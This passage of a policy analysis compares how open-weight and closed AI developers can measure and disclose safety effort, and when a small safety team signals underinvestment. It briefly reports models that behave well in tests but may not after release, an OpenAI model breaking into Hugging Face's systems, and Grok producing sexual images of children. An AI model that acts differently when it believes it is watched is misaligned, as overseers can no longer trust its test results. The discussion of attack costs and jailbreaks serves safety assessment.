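| Capability testers as a share of employees | 1.2% | 1.2% | Equal |
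| Capability testing per release | 10 person-years | 4 person-years | A leads 2.5 to 1 |

A has 350 more safety staff than B. It has 210 more people on operating work and 150 more on core work, but none on weight release, where B has ten. Most of the gap therefore comes from running a service, though the difference in core staff is still large.

B leads only if the count includes its weight-release staff and excludes A's operating staff. This count is a reasonable measure of how much work each company puts into the model itself, which is what matters for a copy running on a stranger's machine. But it is a poor measure of which company takes safety more seriously, because it credits B for precautions that open release forces on it and ignores the precautions that a hosted service lets A take. Comparing the core alone is the better starting point for that question.

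Even the core share is unreliable when a team is small. If B reclassified six of its ten weight-release staff as general red-teamers, its core share would rise to 3.6%, the same as A's, without any change in the work being done.

### Choosing the denominator

Both companies assign 1.2% of their employees to capability testing, yet A puts two and a half times as much work into testing each model. The percentages don't show this difference because the work needed to test for a dangerous capability depends on the model and the danger, and hardly at all on how many people the developer employs.

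Zhang identifies three main ways to test whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks: automated assessments, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. An uplift trial that needs 100 participants to give a clear result needs that many whether the developer has 200 employees or 20,000. Biologists also take as long to write a good set of questions for a small company as for a large one.

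Suppose adequate testing takes ten person-years per release. A needs 60 testers, or 1.2% of its staff, and B needs 30, or 3%. A start-up with 200 employees and one release a year needs ten, or 5%. If the start-up matched A's 1.2%, it would have between two and three testers. When a small company and a large one have the same share of staff in testing, the small company's testing therefore looks more adequate than it is.

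A large company may even need less labor per release because it can reuse its tests. If building a set of tests takes 12 person-years and applying it to each model takes two, A would need 24 person-years for six releases, or four per release. B would need 18 for three releases, or six per release. A small developer can avoid some of this work by using tests that governments or universities have built, but it still needs people who can run them and interpret the results.

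Another problem with using total employees as the denominator is that it includes people who don't build models. Suppose 2,000 of A's employees and 800 of B's develop models, and the rest work in areas such as sales and customer support. Core safety staff then equal 9% of A's model developers and 3.75% of B's. Adding B's weight-release staff raises its figure only to 5%, so B no longer leads. Dividing by revenue would also make open-weight developers look better than they should, because a company that gives away its main product could spend a large share of its revenue on safety and still have a tiny safety team.

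A sensible way to compare safety spending is to divide the spending on each kind of work by whatever makes that work grow. For capability tests, this is the number of releases, and for weight-release work, the number of models published. For core research, the number of people developing models is reasonable, because each new training method they invent may create something to check.

Operating work grows with use, so it makes sense to measure it per user or per request. If A has 200 million users and B's service has two million, A has 1.1 operating staff per million users and B has five. B may not be more careful, because even a small service has fixed costs, such as keeping people on call.

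### Staff by function

The simplest way to improve a raw headcount is to break it down by function, as the example does. A headcount reflects work that uses little computing power, such as interviewing biologists about what a terrorist would find difficult or deciding whether a worrying test result should delay a release.

The weakness of counting safety staff is that companies decide who belongs in that group. A developer could double its count by moving the engineers who work on its chatbot's politeness into a "safety" team. It could also lower the count without doing less safety work, by using contractors or having AI agents run routine tests.

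Safety budgets would be easier to compare if companies counted time spent on safety work rather than team membership, and listed contractors on a separate line. Companies could also report separately any work that serves both safety and product quality. If B had another 15 people doing this mixed work, it would report 30 core staff and 15 mixed, and readers would know that its safety share was between 3% and 4.5%.

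Westover and Sheffield wrote a standard for limits on computing power that is also useful for definitions of this kind. Under it, reasonable experts should largely agree on where an activity belongs, even if they disagree about how much good it does. "Testing for biological weapons capability" would probably meet this standard, but "making the model more trustworthy" would not.

The closest existing data are the incomplete answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

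### Testing effort per release

Person-years of testing per release measure how much effort a developer put into looking for dangers before it published or launched a model. According to Zhang, nearly every company with a published safety policy has set capability thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Open-weight and closed developers therefore have a common list of subjects to report on.

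The result depends heavily on what counts as a release. A's 60 testers provide ten person-years for each of its six models. The figure would fall to 3.3 if A also counted 12 minor updates, and rise to 30 if it counted only its two most important models.

Tse and colleagues propose a rule that could settle this. They want developers to repeat tests after material changes, including a change in the release method. Under that rule, a company that first offers a model through its API and later publishes the weights would have to test it both times, even if the weights stay the same. The second round can be short for questions that the release method doesn't affect, such as how much the model knows about viruses, but it has to cover what happens when users can retrain the model.

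Person-years also don't measure how demanding the tests were. One company might spend four person-years on questions that any good model can answer, while another spends them imitating a skilled criminal group. Zhang proposes a standard description of the imagined attacker, covering technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers would complete it before testing so that they could not choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial.

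Without such a description, two companies could both honestly report "four person-years of testing for cyber misuse" even if one tested against a novice with $1,000 and a week, and the other against a team with $1 million and a year.

Developers should also have a separate line for work by outsiders, such as the universities and security companies that tested GLM-5.3. Otherwise it would be hard to tell what the developer itself contributed.

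Many developers describe their tests in the documents they publish with a model, but they rarely say how many hours or how much money the tests took. Even OpenAI's unusually detailed account of its worst-case test for gpt-oss omits the cost. This measure would therefore require new disclosures, but companies could produce them from ordinary project records.

### Safety share of research compute

Computing power is easier to check than working time because companies can log every job that runs on their chips. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers computing power among the most verifiable inputs to AI research and development.

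Anthropic's figure of about 6% is closer to a measure of the common core than it first appears. IT之家 reports that the company left out the computing used for safety classifiers, which mostly belongs to *H*, and any work that improves both capabilities and safety. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons. Another developer that included either could report a higher share without doing more safety work.

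Larsen and Dean describe in some detail how companies could produce such figures regularly. A company would log each job with the chip-hours it used, who ran it, and the code and data involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. With frequent reports, one unusual week would be much less likely to mislead readers.

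The proposal is meant to slow the development of more capable AI, so its categories do not quite suit a comparison of safety work. Larsen and Dean classify any research that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and they list data filtering as a central example. They presumably mean filtering that makes a model smarter, but a strict reading would also include the removal of biological weapons material. That would hide one of the most useful precautions an open-weight developer can take, so a comparison of safety work would need a separate line for this kind of filtering.

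The share can also rise without any additional safety work. In Larsen and Dean's example, non-capabilities research makes up about 6% of research computing. If the company cut capabilities research from 64% to 19% of all its computing power and left other research unchanged, that share would rise to about 17%. A company that wants to slow the race might welcome this change, but its safety researchers would have no more chips than before.

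The percentage of a budget spent on safety also depends on the company's size. A worst-case fine-tuning test that uses $1 million of computing takes 1% of a $100 million research budget but 0.1% of a $1 billion budget. Developers should therefore publish the amount spent alongside the percentage.

Companies could also cheat. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to check that the computing they can see matches the company's claims and that the company is not using more elsewhere. Larsen and Dean worry in particular about research run on outside computers and capabilities work given a harmless label. They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error could be larger than the entire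 4% that their example gives to non-capabilities research. An audit could therefore be precise enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research but too imprecise to compare two small safety programmes.

Compute shares miss work that needs little computing. Westover and Sheffield treat such work as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on computing power, but it includes many safety activities. A company with excellent biosecurity experts and few large experiments would look careless on this measure alone.

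### Effort needed to defeat the safeguards

Testers can measure the skill, time and money an attacker needs to get dangerous help from a model, rather than what the developer spends on safety. With a closed model, the attacker has to get that help through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, the attacker has to remove the protection built into the weights. A developer cannot improve the result by renaming a team as a safety team, and a cheap safeguard counts as much as an expensive one that is equally hard to defeat.

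Published results are hard to compare because they use different units. Anthropic counted the hours people spent trying to get past its classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues counted the training steps and the amount of text needed to retrain a filtered model. Both could be converted into dollars, but two attacks that each cost $500 are not equivalent if one requires a machine learning expert and the other requires only patience. Zhang's description of the attacker would also be useful here.

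The cost per attacker also depends on whether each one has to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of attackers, from ordinary users who rely on other people's methods to organisations with as much money and expertise as a developer. Suppose a professional team spends $50,000 removing an open-weight model's safeguards and posts the result, and 10,000 people download it. That averages $5 per download, all of it already paid by the team. People can also share a method for getting around a closed model's safeguards, but the developer may find and block it. A useful report would therefore give the cost to the first attacker, the cost to people who copy the attack, and how long the attack kept working.

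Developers can make their safeguards look stronger by reporting results against a weak attack, such as the one type of fine-tuning they trained the model to resist. Tse and colleagues list many other ways to tamper with weights, including merging two models, removing parts of one, and changing its internal signals while it runs. They also cite research showing that common tests of durability can make reviewers overconfident. The fairest number to publish is the cost of the cheapest successful attack found so far, updated whenever someone finds a cheaper one.

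Any researcher can attack an open-weight model without permission, but only people the company approves can examine a closed model's weights. Outsiders will probably find more weaknesses in the open model, partly because more of them can examine it. A closed developer that wants a fair comparison needs to give independent testers enough access to find its model's weaknesses too.

A safeguard's importance depends on the dangerous capabilities it blocks as well as the effort needed to defeat it, and a model may have few such capabilities. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. A $20 attack on a model with no useful information about pathogens may matter less than a $20,000 attack on one that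 could guide someone through making them.

### Residual risk under the actual release method

Residual risk is the risk left after accounting for the safeguards that will operate under the chosen release method. An estimate for a closed model can include the effects of classifiers, monitoring and bans, as long as they are working when the model launches. An estimate for downloaded copies has to leave out any safeguard that a user can remove.

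For example, suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use each of two models for the same crime. The closed developer's safeguards stop 95% of them, leaving 50. Its model is very capable, so it gives useful help to half of those, or 25 people. The open-weight model's safeguards stop only 20%, leaving 800. But its developer filtered the training data well, so the model gives useful help to only 2% of those, or 16 people. Here the open-weight model leaves less risk, even though its safeguards are far easier to defeat.

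The result depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely. If a less effective filter let the open-weight model help 5% of the remaining 800 people, it would help 40 people, not 16. If the lack of monitoring attracted twice as many criminals, the original 16 would become 32. Either change would make the open-weight model the riskier one.

Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API, and that developers should reflect this when they report and use the estimates. They could do this by publishing a range. In the example, a decision-maker would understand the choice much better from "25, probably between 15 and 35" and "16, possibly as high as 80" than from the two central numbers alone.

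A closed developer's estimate should include the chance that its controls will fail. Someone could steal the weights, and the monitoring and bans would then no longer apply. A developer with poor security should assume a higher chance of theft. The estimate should also include what the company knows about attacks that already get past its classifiers.

Residual risk is the measure closest to what people want to know, but it is the hardest to obtain. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Tse and colleagues, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release. A company that judges its own risk also has an incentive to make favourable assumptions.

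Developers publish risk assessments, but they use different thresholds and assume different attackers, so one company's "low risk" may describe the same danger as another's "moderate risk." For now, residual risk works better as a structured argument that outsiders can challenge than as a score for ranking companies.

### Why effort and results can diverge

Staff, testing and computing measure effort, while residual risk and the cost of defeating safeguards measure results. Effort and results often don't rise together.

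Data filtering worked well for O'Brien and colleagues but had little visible effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues add that removing an entire field of science from the training data seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Two companies could therefore spend the same amount on equally careful filters and get different results because they chose different targets.

A developer can also benefit from work it did not pay for. Casper and colleagues note that several open dataset projects have published the tools they used to select and clean their data. A small company that adopts a good published filter could get an excellent result with a few staff, but it would score poorly on measures of effort because it did not build the filter itself.

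Some models are harder to make safe than others. A company whose model can find serious flaws in banking software may need hundreds of people to reduce the risk to the level of a weaker model that needs almost no safety work. The company could have the largest safety programme in the industry and its model could still pose the most risk. Anyone who looked only at results might blame the safety team for a danger that came from the model's capabilities.

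Effort can also take years to improve results. A researcher who spends 2026 learning how to detect deception in models may do nothing for that year's release and a great deal for one in 2028. A company may also get a good result because nobody has yet tried a new attack on its model. Results are better evidence about a particular model today, but effort is a better guide to whether a company has people looking for problems that existing tests do not cover.

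### A short disclosure form

Open-weight and closed developers could fill in the same form, updating the lines on staff and computing once a year and completing the others for each release.

| Item | What every developer reports | What depends on the release method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Core staff (*C*) | Full-time equivalents, including contractors, with capability testers and mixed work shown separately | Nothing |
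| 2. Hosted-service staff (*H*) | Full-time equivalents, with the number of users or requests | Covers only the developer's own service; zero if it has none |
| 3. Weight-release staff (*W*) | Full-time equivalents, with the number of models published | Zero for a company that publishes no weights |
| 4. Testing for this release | Person-years, computing used, outside help and a description of the imagined attacker | An open release includes tests of modified versions |
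| 5. Research computing | Amount and share used for safety, with data filtering and mixed work shown separately | Excludes computing used to serve customers |
| 6. Effort to defeat the safeguards | Skill, time and money needed for the cheapest known attack, and the cost of copying it | Through the service for a closed model; with full access to the weights for an open one |
| 7. Residual risk | Main remaining dangers, with a range and the assumptions behind it | Counts only safeguards that users of that release cannot remove |

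A company that releases both open-weight and closed models, such as Meta or OpenAI, would complete lines 4, 6 and 7 separately for each model. It could report core staff once, because dividing a researcher's time between models would add false precision.

Current rules mostly require companies to describe what they do. Zhang summarises California's SB 53 as requiring frontier developers to share how they govern AI and reduce its risks, and the EU's AI Act as requiring documentation and transparency. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several recent state laws in similar terms and argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. A company can describe an impressive process without revealing how many people carry it out.

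Voluntary safety policies have a similar limitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one at the time of writing. These policies set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will use, which provides some of the background for lines 4 and 7. But they contain promises about method, not the amounts and results that the form requires.

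Larsen and Dean's proposal comes closest to line 5. Besides the totals, they want each company to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Readers could then judge the labels. Companies could first publish the figures in the framework that SB 53 already requires. Larsen and Dean would later move them into financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation, where a false statement would have serious legal consequences.

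For line 4, developers could adopt Zhang's description of attackers without waiting for a law. For line 7, they could draw on the framework by Tse and colleagues.

The three staff lines have the least support in existing rules or proposals, although they would take the least work to complete. An auditor could check them against payroll records, contractors' invoices and a sample of interviews. Companies that consider exact numbers confidential could report ranges, but these would have to be narrow for small teams. A range of 10 to 50, for example, would cover both a core team too small to test three models a year properly and one that could do it well.

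## When a small safety team is evidence of underinvestment

A developer may have a small safety team because it neglects safety or because it has less safety work to do. You need to decide what counts as underinvestment before you can tell which is true, because a company can meet one standard and fall short of another.

### Three meanings of underinvestment

A company can underinvest by spending less than its rivals, but this comparison works only if the figures cover the same work, and it depends on how careful the rivals are. A developer could match the leader in every respect and still do too little. In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ and found that none of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

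A company can also spend less than the risk warrants. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

*c* < *p* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is how much it lowers the probability of a disaster, and *L* is the loss from the disaster. If a $1 million test lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $10 million of expected harm and is well worth its cost. Nobody knows *p* or *L* accurately for an AI model, but the formula doesn't include rivals' spending or the developer's size.

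Finally, a company can spend less than it promised or than the law requires. This is the easiest standard to check, but it favours companies that promise little. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, so it had no comparable pledge to weaken. Legal duties also vary by place, so a Chinese developer could lawfully skip an assessment at home that a Californian one must make. State laws in California, New York and Illinois, not all of them in force yet, require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. China has no binding national rules on assessing such risks.

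### The cost-structure argument

An open-weight developer with a small safety team can defend itself in three steps:

1. Much of a closed developer's safety total is operating work.
2. An open-weight developer cannot do that work on downloaded copies.
3. A developer is not at fault for omitting work that it cannot do.

On this argument, a lower total is no evidence of underinvestment.

The first step is true of some totals but not others. For example, the Future of Life Institute's survey leaves out much of the operating work, so operating work explains little of any gap between the staff counts that companies report to the institute.

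The second step is correct but incomplete, because most large open-weight developers also run their own services. Z.ai, for example, needs people to monitor its apps and API, just as a closed developer with the same number of users would.

The second step also does not cover training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which any developer can do before release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Refusal training would not have stopped a determined attacker, who could strip it out of the downloaded weights, but it would have protected Z.ai's own service, where users cannot change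 the weights.

The third step is the weakest. It relies on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but the developer made this work impossible by publishing the weights. Nobody blames satellite makers for having no repair crew, because they cannot reach a satellite in orbit, but they would deserve blame if they tested it no more thoroughly before launch than a machine they could repair. Similarly, a developer that will lose control of a model once it is published has reason to do more beforehand.

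The developer can also keep the weights private, which is a realistic option even for companies known for open models. The Future of Life Institute lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max as closed, although Alibaba publishes the weights of many less capable Qwen models. A company that withheld the weights would gain fewer users than it hoped, but if it publishes them for commercial reasons, the consequences result from its own choice.

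Even if all three steps held, a small safety total would still be some evidence of neglect, though weak. In an invented example, 50 of 100 open-weight developers neglect the common core of safety work, and 45 of those 50 have a small safety total. So do 40 of the 50 careful developers, because they have little operating work. Of the 85 developers with a small total, 45, or 53%, are therefore neglectful, which is only slightly more than the 50% among all developers. Missing tests for dangerous capabilities can be much stronger evidence. If 40 of the neglectful developers and 10 of the careful ones publish no such tests, 80% of the developers without published tests are neglectful.

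### Marginal risk as a defence

A developer can accept all this and reply that its model adds little risk to what already exists. Tse and colleagues agree that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. This lowers *p* in the formula above. If the release adds only a twentieth of the risk assumed earlier, the $1 million test prevents $500,000 of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

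*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is the best-known comparison of open and closed models. It estimates that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

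The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems suited to a technically trained novice to problems that need more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack without help. One required 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer of these tests, and because a model may get stuck due to poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

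Criminals cannot freely use everything a closed model can do, because its developer trains it to refuse, screens its answers and bans accounts. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On that view, a four-month gap gave defenders four months to prepare but does not excuse the release, even though more capable closed models were already on the market.

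The right baseline is what an attacker could already get in practice, which includes older open models and closed models whose safeguards fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These weaknesses help the marginal-risk defence only until the companies patch them.

A model can also add risk by being cheaper to use, even if it can't do anything new. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker trying the same thing against a thousand targets would pay $12,500 with Opus 4.5 and $280 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

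The defence works better for developers that follow than for those that lead. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, so its release increased what people could do without a company monitoring them. A weaker open model published the next day would have added much less. GLM-5.2 did not lead for long. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American government test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but much worse than the leading American models.

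The gap in months also depends on the method and the date. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a different index and places Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when closed models improve quickly. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so.

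That jump makes today's open models look less dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the defence for now. But it also leaves their developers less time than they may think. If the lag stays at around six months, an open-weight model with similar abilities will appear in the first half of 2027. A developer that wants to filter the training data for such a model already needs people working on the filtering.

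A larger problem for the defence is that someone has to measure the marginal risk. A developer that hasn't tested its model for dangerous capabilities doesn't know how much risk its release adds. Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Outsiders can do the testing, but often too late to affect the decision to publish. AISI, for example, planned to test Kimi K3 only once the weights were public. AISI's estimate also covers only hacking, so a developer can't use it to argue that a model adds little risk in biology.

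A small marginal risk can therefore justify a small safety programme, but only if the developer has run, or can cite, tests showing that the risk is small.

### The benefits of openness

Open-weight developers also argue that their models do a lot of good. AISI says that users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Tse and colleagues add that open models can reduce the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and can serve speakers of less common languages, whom closed developers may not prioritise.

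People disagree about how far the benefits extend to security. After an OpenAI model broke into its systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help to fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. The Next Web summarises the argument as being that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

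These benefits can justify publishing a model that carries some risk. They are a much weaker reason to skip safety work, because most of that work doesn't reduce them. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers gets the same privacy whether or not the developer tested the model's answers about viruses before release. A developer has to weigh safety against these benefits only when a precaution delays the release or makes the model worse at something useful, as filtering out information about hacking can.

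When weights are public, outside researchers can partly replace a developer's own safety work by looking for flaws that a small team would have missed. But they usually start after publication, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model if the researchers find a serious flaw.

Mistral used a version of this defence in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, replying that the Index penalises open-source work. It said that businesses using its models can build in the controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Mistral has since supplied one such control, a small open-weight classifier called Shieldstral that screens text and images. Mistral's defence is a reasonable answer to the complaint that its models refuse too little, but it doesn't explain why the company has no published safety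 framework, even though publishing one would not stop customers from adapting its models.

### Practices that open release does not prevent

A better test than team size is to look for practices that any developer could follow, whatever its release method. Three are especially useful because outsiders can often see whether a developer follows them:

- tests for dangerous capabilities, with published results
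- testing by outsiders before release
- a published safety framework

All three are possible for a developer that publishes its weights, and they are more valuable when a release is irreversible. An open-weight developer's framework could state, for example, how capable a model would have to be before the company kept its weights private.

The Future of Life Institute's Index of July 2026 covers all three. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in six areas, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66. The table gives the results for xAI and for five companies known for open models.

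| Company | Model assessed | Overall grade | Published capability tests | Outside testing before release | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark (closed) | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (open) | D− (0.88) | None linked to risk | None | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max (closed) | D− (0.87) | None found | None found | No |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 (closed) | F (0.65) | Some | Not specified | Yes |
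| DeepSeek | V4 (open) | F (0.47) | None found | None found | No |
| Mistral | Large 3 (open) | F (0.33) | None found | None found | No |

Only three of these six models were open-weight. Meta had not yet published Muse Spark Open when the Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so Meta's grade reflects how it handled a closed model.

Meta did all three things. It published tests of Muse Spark for chemical, biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks. It also brought in outside specialists, including Apollo Research, which looked for signs of deception, and SecureBio. Reviewers praised how its framework identifies threats. Its D+ partly reflects matters that have little to do with this work, such as a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising the company.

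The reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than other Chinese companies and credited its arrangements for handling incidents. But it had no published framework and told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. Z.ai had published one relevant result, a score of 43.2% on the CyberGym hacking test. The Index notes the score but doesn't treat it as a risk assessment, because Z.ai presented it only as a measure of ability. The company had already paid for the test, but to use the result as a safety measure, someone would have had to decide what score would make a model too dangerous to publish.

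Alibaba scored almost the same as Z.ai. Its model did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected, and they credited the company for being open about the model's tendency to misbehave. Alibaba also had no published framework or capability tests. The reviewers found little to assess at DeepSeek. They marked Mistral down for weak benchmark results and for leaders who play down and sometimes dismiss the risks of advanced AI.

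The grades are not completely independent of team size, because the reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher marks in the safety frameworks area for having dedicated safety teams. Using those marks to judge whether Z.ai's team was adequate would partly count the team twice. Using the three practices in the table avoids that problem.

### xAI and gpt-oss as checks

xAI's results suggest that open release is not the main cause of low grades. xAI had reported only four safety staff in 2025, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, with an F, even though it hosted its flagship model and had every means of control that hosting allows.

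The reviewers' criticisms of xAI had little to do with what the company was able to do. According to the Future of Life Institute, they found "gaping holes" in its capability tests, including no data on whether its model could speed up AI research. xAI had a framework with danger thresholds, but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. It paid outsiders to report ordinary security flaws, but the programme excluded unsafe behaviour by the model. Reviewers also cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, the sort of harm that filters on a hosted service are meant to prevent.

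Alibaba's result suggests the same thing. Qwen 3.5 Max was closed, so releasing its weights cannot explain the lack of published capability tests.

These cases show that closed developers can fail too, but not how often small teams lead to failure. The Index has no staff numbers for most of the companies that did well, so nobody can check whether their teams were larger.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the opposite case. OpenAI tested the model extensively before releasing it, including by retraining it for dangerous tasks, which shows that publishing weights doesn't prevent a developer from testing them. But OpenAI had a large closed business to pay for the work, and some other open-weight developers may not be able to afford as much. The release hardly affected OpenAI's place in the Index, which assessed the company mainly on GPT-5.5.

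### Other explanations for low grades

A small company may lack the people for a thorough testing programme. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers to apply the same absolute standards regardless of size. That is fair for judging whether a model is safe enough, because a bioweapon is just as dangerous if a small company's model helped to design it. Size matters more when comparing companies with their rivals, since the fixed cost of testing takes a larger share of a small budget. But small size can't explain Alibaba's result, and writing a framework takes only a few people.

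Limited disclosure is a more serious problem. The Index relies mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute says this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The four companies that didn't answer its survey, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, missed a chance to describe unpublished work. A missing entry in the table is therefore weaker evidence of poor practice than Z.ai's direct answer that it had commissioned no outside tests.

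If a developer reports no capability tests, that is still some evidence that it ran none or ran them poorly. Such tests help a developer's reputation, so a company that had done them well would usually have a reason to mention them. The main exception is a company that found something alarming and released the model anyway, which would also reflect badly on it.

National regulation also affects what companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects them to do other things, such as register algorithms and label AI-generated content. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford University as saying that Chinese rules focus more on political content and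 social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

Z.ai's test results fit this pattern. AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, measures how often a model refuses inappropriate requests in 314 risk categories. The Future of Life Institute reports that the open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 out of 1, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.93 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.86. But its successor, GLM-5.2, refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. Z.ai may have invested heavily in the kinds of safety its regulators care about and very little in others. A headcount could not show this, because the same people could have done either kind of work.

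Regulation explains less about Mistral. The company is based in France, under the EU's AI Act, and it still came last.

Some indicators may penalise open release itself. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all did badly on the indicator for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning because they publish the weights of their main models without tamper-resistant protection, which no developer yet knows how to make reliable. This supports Mistral's complaint. However, publishing weights also earns a company marks on an indicator for user privacy, because people can run the models privately.

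The fine-tuning indicator has little effect on the overall grades. It is one of nine indicators in its area, and that area is one of six. If reviewers weighted all nine equally, it would determine 1/54 of the total, or at most 0.08 points. Reviewers could choose their own weights, so the effect may be larger. But even a perfect mark for the whole area would leave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral below about 1.4, compared with 2.01 for Google DeepMind in third place.

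The reviewers' opinions could also have affected the grades. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. One of the six areas is existential safety, where a company that doesn't believe in such risks will do badly, though the leading companies also did badly, with no grade above D+. Leaving that area out would slightly increase Anthropic's lead over Z.ai. The panel's views may have influenced grades in other areas too, which is another reason to rely more on whether a framework or a test exists than on the letter grade.

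The Index also doesn't cover Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model in the joint government test. Anyone judging Moonshot's safety team has to look for the same three practices themselves.

### Reading team size alongside these practices

A small safety team at an open-weight developer is good evidence that the developer spends less on safety than the risk warrants when its models are near the open-weight frontier, the team is small even for common-core work, and the three practices are missing without a better explanation. This evidence doesn't show that the developer broke a promise or a law, which depends on what it promised and where it operates.

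If a developer has the practices in place, a small safety team probably reflects efficient work, outside help or a small hosted service. If it lacks them but its models are well behind others already available, low marginal risk may be a sufficient defence, provided someone has measured that risk.

DeepSeek comes close to meeting the conditions. Its V4-Pro was one of the two open-weight models that AISI chose as likely leaders in hacking, and the Index found none of the three practices at the company. But DeepSeek has not given the Future of Life Institute a team size, so the case that it underinvests rests only on the missing practices. The same is true of Mistral, which would also have a stronger argument than DeepSeek that its models add little risk if tests confirmed that they are well behind the leaders.

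Z.ai is the only one of the three that has published a headcount, listing "10+" people in its Safety Center. For GLM-5, the small team and the lack of outside testing or a risk framework all suggested underinvestment. That evidence changed within months. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave outside experts access before publishing the model in August, and in November it co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models. The framework contains recommendations for developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to stopping a release at any particular level of danger.

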